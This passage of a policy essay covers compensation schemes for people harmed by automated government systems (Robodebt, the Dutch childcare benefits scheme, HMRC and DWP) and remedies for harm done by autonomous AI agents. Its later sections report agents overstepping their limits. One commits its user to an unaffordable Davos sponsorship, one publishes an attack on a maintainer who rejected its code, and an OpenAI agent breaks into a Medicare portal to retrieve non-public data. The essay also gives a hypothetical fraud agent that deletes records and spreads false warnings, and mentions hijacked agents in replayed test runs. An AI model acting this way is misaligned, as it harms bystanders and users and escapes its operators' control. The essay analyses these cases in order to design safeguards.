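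HMRC's phone confirmations were a compromise and may have let some ineligible families keep their benefits. By April 2026, HMRC had found 38 per cent of cases ineligible, compared with 54 per cent in the pilot. If lax checking explained the whole gap, about 3,800 families would have kept benefits they were not due, costing just over £5 million a year if each had one child. The real number is probably lower, because the longer search period may also have brought in more eligible families.

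Failing to answer a letter or call is weak evidence that someone has left the country. In January 2026, HMRC had 5,600 open cases in which nobody had answered its letters or calls, and it deemed those people to have emigrated (PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026)). Its count of ineligible families rose from 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, then fell by about 300 by July as some asked HMRC to look at their cases again. HMRC should check a sample of the remaining unanswered cases against school or medical records, with legal safeguards, before treating them all as emigrants.

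It also left further losses to the families to claim, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 of them £3,200 in total.

Missing records make it harder to correct everyone. DWP has deleted some older Carer's Allowance files because data protection law limits how long it may keep them. It plans an online form for those carers, but they will have to realise on their own that they may have been affected, so many will probably never apply. Keeping every file forever, however, increases the risk of exposing personal data. A fault in MiDAS may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of nearly 1.9 million workers. An operator could instead keep a minimal record of each adverse decision, with the rule version, the amount and a way to reach the person, for as long as it can collect the debt.

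Restoring one benefit can also affect another. About two-thirds of Carer's Allowance claimants receive Universal Credit, which DWP reduces by the amount of the allowance. If DWP withdrew the allowance and paid extra Universal Credit for the same weeks, restoring the allowance could create a new overpayment. DWP does not expect to offset such sums automatically before 2027–28, so staff need to check both benefits before refunding a carer.

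Some people would rather not hear from the operator. Sayce found that carers felt ashamed of their debts and that some had not told even close family. DWP says that most carers need do nothing and that it will contact them during the reassessment only if it needs information (UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026)). That spares them some distress, but a carer who hears nothing for two years cannot tell whether DWP has her on its list. A page showing the status of her case would let her check without a letter arriving at home.

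## Paying compensation

A refund returns the money an operator wrongly took, but it doesn't cover the losses that followed. Suppose the Australian woman with the false debt of A$5,850 pays it by credit card, falls behind on her rent, loses her flat and becomes depressed. A refund three years later still leaves her with the card interest, the cost of moving and the illness. An operator can work out a refund from its own records but usually knows nothing about these losses, so it tends to pay for them late, as Michigan did, or not at all.

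### What Australia has paid for Robodebt

The Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) writes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It took money from about 381,000 of them. It has paid, or agreed to pay, three sums.

| Payment | Amount | What it is for | When people get it |
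|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | A$751 million | The money taken | Mostly late 2020 |
| 2021 settlement | A$112 million, including legal costs | Time without the money | September 2022 |
| 2026 settlement | A$475 million, less fees | Further financial loss, distress and illness | From late 2026 until at least mid-2028 |

The refunds averaged just under A$2,000 per person. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* describes the 2021 settlement payments as similar to the interest people could have earned on the money. People who had repaid more and gone without the money for longer received more, according to a payment letter from Services Australia (2022). The A$112 million settlement was about 15 per cent of the refunds, or an average of at most A$294 for each person who had repaid something.

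The 2021 settlement paid nothing for distress or illness. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that Justice Murphy thought the negligence claim was weak because the claimants probably could not show that the government owed them a duty of care. He also saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known averaging was unreliable. He approved the settlement but was troubled that almost a third of the 648,000 people in the class action had no right to any money.

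The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the settlement so that they could bring a new claim for misfeasance in public office. They would have had to prove that officials either knew they were acting unlawfully and causing harm or were recklessly indifferent to both. The government settled in 2025 without admitting liability. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, called settling "the just and fair thing to do". Beach approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026.

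The government will pay up to A$548.5 million under the second Robodebt settlement: A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) puts the total cost of Robodebt at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include debts the government cancelled but had never collected, since the refunds and both settlements add up to only A$1.41 billion.

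### How the A$475 million will be shared

About 125,000 people have registered for the new settlement, according to Garbutt-Young, which is 29 per cent of the 433,000 who had unlawful debts. Beach puts the rate at around 34.4 per cent, probably because he counted from a smaller group. On either figure, about two-thirds or more of the people with a possible claim will get nothing from this settlement.

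Dividing A$475 million by 125,000 gives an average of A$3,800. The actual average will be nearer A$3,500, because A$35 million goes to the litigation funder, which financed the case in return for a share of the proceeds. The funder had asked for A$71.25 million and has gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). If it won the full amount, the average would fall to about A$3,200.

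Most claimants will probably receive less than the average, because they can choose between two kinds of payment and Beach expected a large majority to take the first:

- *A fixed payment.* People who repaid an unlawful debt get A$1,750 without further evidence. The amount is A$1,000 for people who repaid nothing, or who turned out on a proper calculation to owe at least as much as they had paid. They must show that the debt caused them some other loss.
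- *An individual assessment.* Claimants can recover any financial loss they prove, up to A$20,000 for distress and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. They can also claim interest, and further damages if the government's conduct made the harm worse.

The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. They have to go through an individual assessment. People get nothing if their debts were based on income details they supplied after receiving a Robodebt letter.

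If 100,000 people took A$1,750 each, they would use A$175 million and leave about A$10,600 for each of the other 25,000. If the individual awards total more than the money left, the administrator will reduce them all by the same proportion, although the evidence before Beach suggested any reduction would be small. Any money left after all payments goes back to the government.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives expected dates of October 2026 to March 2027 for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the start of individual payments. Beach had seen an estimate that all individual payments would be finished by the end of July 2028, so the timetable may already be delayed. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 could wait twelve years for compensation.

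The administration budget of A$60 million works out at A$480 per registered person. It is separate from the A$475 million, and an independent assessor checks the bills. One victim still objected that the sum was "clearly manifestly excessive". It would be excessive if the scheme made only fixed payments, but most of the money presumably goes on individual assessments.

People can also lose compensation after receiving it if a benefits agency treats it as income and cuts their payments. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out exemptions from tax, income tests and recovery. Parliament passed a bill for some of these exemptions in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), and the income tax exemption is to follow. People on benefits must still report changes in their savings.

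### The Dutch childcare benefits scheme

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded back all their childcare benefit over small mistakes. Software scored applications for risk, but officials and a harsh reading of the law caused much of the harm. The government later decided to pay a flat €30,000 to each parent who passed a quick initial check, before it knew what each had lost. A case handler then examined each year of benefit in a full assessment.

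The progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) gives the formula. Parents receive 25 per cent of the amount by which the authority disadvantaged them, as compensation for financial harm, and €500 for distress for every six months between the first bad news and the decision on the full assessment. If the authority wrongly reclaimed €12,000 and that period lasted eight years, the formula gives €3,000 plus €8,000. Adding the €12,000 itself brings the total to only €23,000, so the parent receives the €30,000 minimum.

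By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. The average award was about €40,400. About 61 per cent received no more than the €30,000 minimum, while 1,864 parents received over €90,000.

The initial check was fast but missed many victims. About 14,800 parents who failed it were later found to be victims in the full assessment, according to the government's written answers in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). They make up a third of all recognised victims. Another 5,286 parents gave up after failing. Roughly 43 per cent of those who failed but continued turned out to be victims, so some of the 5,286 probably were too, although people with weak cases had more reason to stop.

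The full assessments took years. By early December 2021, 49,491 parents had applied and officials had completed 5,333 assessments. Officials had finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025, but 8,703 objections to various decisions were still open. The law allows 12 weeks, plus one six-week extension, for an objection that goes to an advisory committee, but the committee's part alone was taking 21 weeks. Courts had set officials a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and officials had missed it 14,083 times.

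Parents whose losses exceed what the formula pays can claim for additional damage, but only after the full assessment. By March 2026, about 19,000 had done so and officials had settled 3,300 of these claims. State secretary Sandra Palmen acknowledged in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) that these parents had waited a long time. The government still aims to finish by the end of 2027, but says that slow objections or a rush of complex claims could cause delays.

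The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or €158,000 per recognised victim, and the government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total. Only €1.7 billion of the money spent went on the flat payments and full assessments. Part of the rest went on debt relief, help from local councils, and payments to children and former partners, so not all of it was overhead.

Debt relief matters because creditors could otherwise take the compensation. BOinK's *Korte samenvatting 14e voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie (VGR)* (2023), a summary by an association of childcare parents, explains that recognised victims have their public debts cancelled and their private arrears dealt with. By March 2026 the government had helped 99 per cent of victims with public debts, and 99 per cent of those who had asked for help with private debts had received a decision.

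### Should people have to register?

The Australian government knows who repaid an unlawful debt and gives the administrator that information. A person entitled to A$1,750 has nothing to prove, so registration mainly tests whether she noticed a message and filled in a form. One objector told the court that victims, many of them vulnerable, were "unlikely to appreciate the need to register", especially as they had not needed to in 2021. (The 2022 payment letter does list the number of people registered among the factors in the calculation, so the earlier process may not have been fully automatic.)

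Beach agreed that many victims struggle with officialdom and let in late registrants, but he thought registration was appropriate in such a complex settlement. The larger payments are affordable only because most victims did not register. Paying A$1,750 to all 381,000 people who had repaid something would cost A$667 million, more than the A$475 million available before fees. Sharing what is left after fees equally among them would give each person A$1,154 and leave nothing extra for people who became ill.

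Agreeing an amount per person would be fairer than fixing the total first, though a government will want to know its maximum bill before it signs. A reasonable compromise is to pay a smaller sum automatically to everyone in the records and require registration only for larger claims. The administrator would still need current bank details, but giving an account number is easier than joining a legal process.

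Registration is easier to justify when an operator cannot tell from its records whom it harmed. The Dutch scheme invited any parent to apply, and 37 per cent of applicants had not been recognised as victims by the end of 2025. Officials had to examine their cases too, which lengthened the wait for everyone else.

### A flat sum or proof of loss

In a hypothetical example, a faulty system has harmed 100,000 people, and all of them have received refunds. Beyond the refunded money, 70,000 people lost €1,000 each, 25,000 lost €4,000 each and 5,000 lost €30,000 each, a total of €320 million. The operator doesn't know how much each person lost.

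A flat scheme automatically pays everyone the average loss of €3,200 and costs €20 per person to administer. An individual scheme pays proven losses in full. Its staff can assess 15,000 claims a year, at €1,000 per claim. In the three groups, 35, 60 and 80 per cent of people apply. A combined scheme automatically pays everyone €1,000 and lets people with larger losses apply for the rest. They apply at the same rates as in the individual scheme.

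| | Flat | Individual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 6 months | Nearly 3 years | 6 months for the flat part, about 15 months for the rest |
| Compensation paid | €320 million | €204.5 million | €261 million |
| Administration | €2 million | €43.5 million | €21 million |
| Paid beyond people's losses | €154 million | None | None |
| Losses left unpaid | €154 million | €115.5 million | €59 million |
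| People paid less than they lost | 30,000 | 56,500 | 11,000 |

The flat scheme is quick and cheap but gives someone who lost €30,000 barely a tenth of that. The individual scheme works well for that person if she applies, but leaves more than half of the victims with nothing. If everyone applied, it would cover all the losses but would take almost seven years and cost €100 million to run.

The combined scheme does best on these figures, partly because its flat payment exactly matches the smallest loss. But if half of the 70,000 people with small losses applied in the hope of more, the extra claims would add more than two years and €35 million. The operator could discourage such claims by publishing examples of what counts as a larger loss and by considering only claims well above the flat sum.

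Victims have criticised both methods. One Australian objector wrote that the fixed payments "do not reflect the severity of the unlawful conduct". Another argued that the individual assessments require medical and financial evidence from people who were too poor at the time to see a doctor or keep records. Beach expected the administrator to be sensible about missing documents. By 6 March 2026, about 116,000 people had registered and the court had received 467 objections, most of which did not concern the terms of the settlement. Beach did not treat the low number of objections as a sign of approval.

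Dutch members of parliament have raised the opposite problem with flat sums, asking how often €30,000 exceeds the actual damage and by how much. The government gave the range of payments but did not answer the question. It may not know, because the flat sum was meant to avoid the slow work of calculating each parent's loss. Overpaying some parents seems justified because it helps others years sooner, but €30,000 is a high minimum, and a lower one would have left more money and staff for people with severe losses.

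### Money while people wait

The Australian scheme makes people choose one kind of payment. Someone who suffered only inconvenience could have A$1,750 by March 2027, but someone who lost her home will sensibly ask for an individual assessment and may get nothing until mid-2028. The administrator could pay the A$1,750 now to everyone who qualifies for it without having to provide evidence, and deduct it from any larger award later. This would cost little, except in the rare case where the final award is less than A$1,750.

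The €30,000 payment in the Netherlands worked as an advance only for parents who passed the initial check. In a written exchange about whether the scheme was failing (Ergin and Palmen, 2025, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*), Ergin, an opposition MP, said that thousands of victims were still waiting, had psychological problems or lived in poverty. Palmen replied that all victims had received €30,000 after an initial check. That is a fair defence for the about 29,000 who passed, but the other 14,800 failed the check and had to wait for the full assessment.

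### Who should run the scheme

A Dutch government unit assesses the claims, which gives it direct access to the files but means that the state judges claims from people it harmed. An independent commission therefore reviews every planned rejection. In 2025 it disagreed in just over 3 per cent of cases, and the unit has always followed its advice. The rate might be low because the rejections were sound or because the commission saw much the same file as the officials. Some mistakes seem to have remained, since 37 per cent of formal decisions on objections went wholly or partly in favour of the person objecting, often because of a calculation error or a year that nobody had assessed.

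Australia's administrator is Gordon Legal, the law firm that brought the class action. The government wanted other firms to be able to compete for the work, and independent lawyers appointed by the court to test the settlement agreed, on a "very close balance". Beach refused because he thought a tender would cause delay and that Gordon Legal would treat vulnerable people with more compassion than, for example, an accounting firm that relied on algorithms.

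His reasons are good, but the firm now decides claims by people it used to represent. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement*, a claimant who is unhappy with her individual assessment can ask for another, but the administrator does that one too. She may need a different lawyer. An outside reviewer for the largest claims would give claimants more protection at modest cost.

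Whether victims get any compensation also depends on legal help. Beach accepted that the case might not have gone ahead without the litigation funder, which will receive between five and six times what it spent. If public money had covered the appeal, at a cost of about A$6 million, the A$35 million could have gone to victims. Public money had already paid for Amato's test case against Robodebt, although governments are reluctant to fund lawsuits against themselves.

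### When a settlement should be final

The Australian settlement binds class members who did nothing, although they get no money from it. Only those who opted out can still sue. A settlement has to be final to some degree, because no government would pay A$475 million if the same people could sue again the next year. Victims also benefit when the dispute ends.

The 2021 settlement was supposed to be final, but it was reopened because the government's own documents later gave victims a much stronger claim. According to the court notice, the lawyers had not received those documents earlier because they were not relevant to the claim as it then stood, so the government had not necessarily concealed them. Even so, it knew far more than the people it was settling with. A settlement should let victims reopen it if the operator's records later show that officials knew the decisions were unlawful.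 The operator would then have a reason to disclose those records before signing.

Accepting a quick flat payment can also prevent people from claiming more. In the Netherlands, 3,337 parents took the €30,000 and declined the full assessment. They cannot claim for additional damage, which requires a full assessment. Some may have been glad to finish with the tax authority, but a parent who had lost a house needed to know before declining that she was giving up the only way to be compensated for it.

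## Adapting remedies to AI agents that act on their own

Every remedy discussed so far responds to a decision about a particular person, such as a refused loan or a suspended account. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps, using tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Its operator may have approved the goal without knowing what the steps would be.

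*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he could not afford. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. In another case, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The person running the agent had reportedly not read the post first. The maintainer was a bystander and so had no customer complaints process to use.

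### An account closed in four minutes

Suppose a payment company assigns an AI agent to stop fraud, and the agent mistakes a furniture seller's Christmas orders for card fraud.

| Time | What happens | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent freezes €8,000 in the seller's account | Yes, by releasing the money |
| 10:01 | It cancels a €2,500 payment to her timber supplier | Partly, since a late payment does not cover losses from the delay |
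| 10:02 | It closes the account and deletes the transaction archive | The account can reopen, but the archive is lost unless a copy exists |
| 10:04 | It warns five other firms that she is a suspected fraudster | No, the company can only send a correction |
| 10:09 | A marketplace's software reads the warning and suspends her shop | Yes, but only the marketplace can do it |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) similarly sorts agents' actions into those that are reversible, those that are "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for them, and those that are irreversible, such as deleting account archives. An operator can already apply this distinction by letting an agent close an account but not delete its archive.

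An AI agent at a payment company might suspect a seller of fraud, close her account, send out a warning about her and delete an archive. If the company tells her only that her account is closed, she won't learn most of what happened. She needs a list of every action the agent took and of everyone who received the warning. The supplier needs a notice too, even though it has no contract with the payment company and may not know that an agent was involved. The company should have to prove the fraud, because the deleted archive may have held the seller's proof that her orders were genuine.

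Interim protection that begins with an appeal comes too late here, because the warnings have gone out even if she appeals at 10:05. The protection has to be a delay before the agent acts. The investigation can also become circular. The marketplace says it suspended the shop because of the warning, and the payment company takes the suspension as a sign that the warning was right. Each firm should have to say what evidence it has that doesn't come from the other.

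A human reviewer at the payment company needs the record of the whole chain and the authority to reopen the account, pay the supplier and send corrections to all five firms. The reviewer cannot reopen the shop. If the marketplace ignores the correction, an EU dispute body could review the shop's suspension but not the warning that led to it.

If the agent closed 400 accounts that week because of the same pattern of orders, a look-back review has to trace 2,000 warnings. Firms may also have to share the compensation. Suppose the seller loses €3,000 in sales, and the marketplace could have prevented half of that loss by checking. She should be able to claim the full sum from the payment company, which can then recover €1,500 from the marketplace. Otherwise she would have to prove each firm's share from records she has never seen. Yao points out that tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs,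 already has tools for dividing liability like this.

### What late notice did after the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public ones, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from emails and texts tabled in parliament.

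| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials know | About 19 September | About 92 |

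Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government caused some of the delay, because OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock.

The known harm is small. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. The government has not published its own report, so outsiders cannot check these claims. At the least, the delay left a vulnerability open to anyone else who found it, presumably for about twelve weeks.

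If the files had held names and Medicare numbers, people would have lost much of their redress because they were notified late. A thief could have used someone's details to take out a loan in July. The victim would have disputed the debt, but she could not have made a claim against OpenAI because she would not have known it was involved. By September, the server records linking her loss to the breach might no longer have existed.

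Australia's response is mainly about reporting incidents to the government. The prime minister's department (PM&C) set *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review that covered reporting duties, notification by AI firms and whether existing penalties deter such incidents. The document does not list redress for affected people as a topic. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but they create no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Ministers also plan a regulator that could penalise AI companies for not reporting cyber incidents quickly, and an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model is under consideration.

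A 72-hour reporting deadline starting on 12 August would have brought the email forward by 26 days, but OpenAI would still have taken up to 54 days to find the breach. Operators should therefore also be required to check what their agents have done.

Incident notices to victims would help with the rest, by letting people protect themselves and preserve evidence. Their main drawback is unnecessary alarm. The Australian privacy regulator, OAIC (2025), counted 211 data breach notifications in 2024 that the law had not required, 18.6 per cent of the total. A sensible rule would require operators to notify anyone whose money, account, record or personal data an agent changed or obtained without authority, but let them report near misses only to the regulator. There is some official interest in faster disclosure. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports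 that the agency may gain powers to make other organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers. Nobody seems to have measured whether notices about agents lead to more redress.

### Identifiers and logs

The marketplace in the example received a warning from an AI agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each running agent a unique identifier, which could also link it to any sub-agents it creates. A separate step, identity binding, would connect the agent to a person or company. With both, the marketplace could tell the seller who had accused her, and could put the agent's other warnings on hold if this one proved false.

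The drawbacks of agent identifiers mostly concern privacy and security. Attackers could steal identifiers or use them to find valuable targets, and some people who run agents, such as whistleblowers, may have good reason to stay anonymous. An intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only to someone with a proper claim. The case for identifiers rests on analogies with aircraft tail numbers and business registration rather than trials with agents. It is also unclear how a firm could require identifiers when ordinary software, which has none, uses the same channels.

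Logs have better support. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking every outside effect to the record that justified it. If that record later proves wrong, the operator can list everything that followed from it, as a look-back review requires. Storage costs little, because an agent that takes 10 million actions a year, with 5 kilobytes of text for each, produces 50 gigabytes. The larger problem is again privacy, since a full log of a payment agent's actions also reveals much about its customers' lives.

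The Medicare breach is evidence that logs are useful, but only once someone reviews them. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which would have been impossible without logs. But the logs didn't help the Australian government in the weeks before anyone at OpenAI looked at them.

### A pause before the irreversible step

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect on the outside world and 115 as irreversible, which is 57 per cent of the tools that change anything. These labels are drafts. When one of them reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 were more severe. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, but there are clearly enough to make a pause worth considering.

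The researchers then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model to see when an approval rule would have stopped the agent until a person approved its next action. The rule required approval before most actions that were hard to undo, and before the agent sent anything out after reading data. In 29 runs, an attacker had hijacked the agent and the researchers could identify the action involved. The rule would have required approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The replay cannot show whether a person would have refused approval.

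The 1,209 harmless tasks led to 1,904 requests for approval, or about 1.6 per task. At two minutes a request, an operator running 10,000 tasks a day would need about 525 hours of review daily, or roughly 65 full-time staff, many of whom would soon approve requests without reading them.

Delaying only the most damaging step is cheaper. The payment company could freeze the money at once but hold the warnings for 24 hours while someone checks them. Suppose a false warning costs the person €600, and a day's delay lets 5 per cent of real fraudsters take €2,000 each from another firm, an average of €100 per fraudster. If *w* is the share of flags that are wrong and the check catches every mistake, the delay is worthwhile when

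600 × w > 100 × (1 − w)

The threshold is passed when more than about 14 per cent of the flags are wrong. It rises to 25 per cent if the check catches only half the mistakes. An operator that doesn't know its error rate cannot make this calculation, and should hold the warnings until it knows that rate.

### What an undo function can restore

Several research systems already reverse an agent's work. *POLAR* (2026) describes one called SagaLLM, which prepares a counter-action for each step in advance and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *POLAR*'s own method works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so a person can inspect them before approving. Such features are still rare in research on long-running agents. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

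Undoing an agent's actions can cause new harm. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the saved original. This erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept that work in the four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged in the four where they overlapped. The payment company would face the same problem if it reset the seller's account to its state at 10:00, because a customer might have paid her at 10:30. It needs to reverse only the agent's actions.

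The researchers set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The warnings fail the last condition because five firms have read them, and a lender will still know what a warning said after it is corrected. The company can still require each recipient by contract to confirm that it has applied any correction.

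Someone also has to pay for reversals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that merchants will resist them, because merchants cannot plan their stock if orders are often reversed. It also warns that easy reversal could make developers and users careless about supervision. Credit cards are a useful precedent, because US law has long let customers dispute fraudulent charges and merchants still accept cards. But the comparison is limited, because a fraud warning, unlike a card payment, is not a standard transaction with a known amount.

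### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the case for ordinary law

A sceptic could reply that none of these measures is necessary, because companies already have to pay for the harm their tools cause. The usual example is a small but clear case involving Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

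In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal summarised the airline's defence as suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He found the airline negligent and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

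*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also expects courts to treat an agent as the instrument of whoever deployed it. Yao notes that California's AB 316 stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US judge allowed a claim that the vendor of AI hiring software had acted as the employer's agent, so suppliers may be liable as well.

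*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to *It was my chatbot not me*, a note by the law firm Lerners LLP. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024), while Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats it as an incremental step from earlier cases on automated tools. Still, the principle that a company is responsible for its own software seems sound regardless of the tribunal's rank.

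The more serious difficulty is that Moffatt's case was unusually easy to prove. Moffatt was a customer, so the airline owed them a duty of care. Moffatt had read the false statement and kept a screenshot, and an employee had admitted in writing that the words were misleading. Only one company was involved, and most of the loss could be calculated from two ticket prices. Even so, the ruling came 15 months after the flights. The furniture seller, by contrast, never saw the warnings about her, and her timber supplier may not be able to show that the payment company owed it any duty.

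*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that agents weaken two foundations of tort law: the link between an action and a human decision, and the manufacturer's ability to foresee harm. The second argument is losing force because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, published incidents mean operators should now expect unauthorised and irreversible actions. Yao accepts that this general kind of harm is foreseeable but thinks that does not settle how to divide the blame. In the Davos case, a court would have to decide whether the man had authorised the sponsorship or the agent chose it without asking him. Yao would use the log of the interaction to settle such questions, and would expect developers to make agents check their limits, confirm important steps and keep that log. Yao's approach comes from legal reasoning about four incidents, and no court has yet shown that it works.

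*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and says that without new systems tying each agent to a legal person in real time, the harm will not be traceable to anyone identifiable. This is right about an anonymous agent that publishes an attack on a stranger, but overstated for the seller, who knows which company closed her account. Ordinary law can therefore decide many of these cases if the victim knows whom to sue and has the evidence, which identifiers, logs and notices would provide. Courts could strengthen the incentive to keep logs by following another part of *Moffatt*. When Air Canada produced no evidence of the correct fare, the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure.

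### Compulsory insurance

A right to damages is worth little if the operator is a one-person business with no money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a model in which every agent must carry liability insurance. The insurer pays the victim, then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to wait while several firms argue over blame. The article compares this with full liability for the person or company behind the agent, and with cryptocurrency collateral held by the agent. It recommends starting with the liability of that person or company and moving gradually towards the other two.

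One of the paper's objections to sponsor liability is that sponsors would keep tight control of their agents, but that would be an advantage for the seller. Collateral, by contrast, can provide too little protection, since a deposit of €1,000 does not cover a loss of €3,000, let alone 400 such losses.

Insurance might not cost much in a normal year. If 10,000 small operators together cause €3 million of harm a year, and the insurer spends 40 per cent of its premiums on administration and profit, each operator pays €500 a year. But many of them use the same underlying model, and a fault that caused €5,000 of harm at each of 2,000 operators would cost €10 million, twice the year's premiums. Insurers also lack the long claims records they have for cars. The case for compulsory cover is so far theoretical. It is strongest for small operators with access to payments or to other people's accounts.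 A large payment company can pay its own claims, and a programmer whose agent only reads files hardly needs cover.

### Can complaints serve as oversight?

When agents act too fast and too often for people to supervise each step, operators could rely on complaints from the people affected to find faults. They would publish a complaints address, count the complaints and fix whatever causes the most trouble. Complaints sometimes reveal a fault early, as calls from families did when HMRC stopped their child benefit. The people affected also know things an auditor would not, such as a seller who knows why her orders doubled in December.

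People can complain only about harm that they notice and can trace to someone. Suppose one agent wrongly closes 1,000 accounts. Of the people affected, 90 per cent notice, 90 per cent of those know whom to blame, and 10 per cent of those complain. Another agent sends 10,000 false warnings to lenders. Only 5 per cent of the people affected notice, only 20 per cent of those can trace the warning to someone, and again 10 per cent of those complain.

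- account closures: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 81 complaints
- false warnings: 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 10 complaints

An operator that relied on complaints would repair the first agent and probably leave the second running, although the second had wronged ten times as many people. The Medicare breach is an extreme case of this problem. According to the published timeline, OpenAI discovered the breach through its own review, with no help from complaints.

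Many complaints are also not evidence of a fault. The OAIC receives about 3,300 privacy complaints a year and closes a significant majority with no further action, for example because the organisation has already dealt with the problem or did not breach the rules. AI tools that file complaints make the count even harder to interpret. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests taking incident reports from agents as well as people, which would help with harms that only another firm's software can observe. The marketplace's system, for instance, could report that the warning contradicted two years of satisfied customers. The paper recognises that spurious reports could overwhelm the people who read them.

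Random audits would find the false warnings quickly because they do not depend on anyone noticing them. They are much worse at finding rare disasters. If one action in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a random sample of 500 actions has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. An operator would have to check about 3,000 actions and find no serious harm before it could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, an agent that takes a million actions a year could do serious harm hundreds of times. Before giving an agent access to a real account, the operator therefore needs to test rare and irreversible actions in a simulation, where it can set up thousands of difficult cases, including deliberate attacks.
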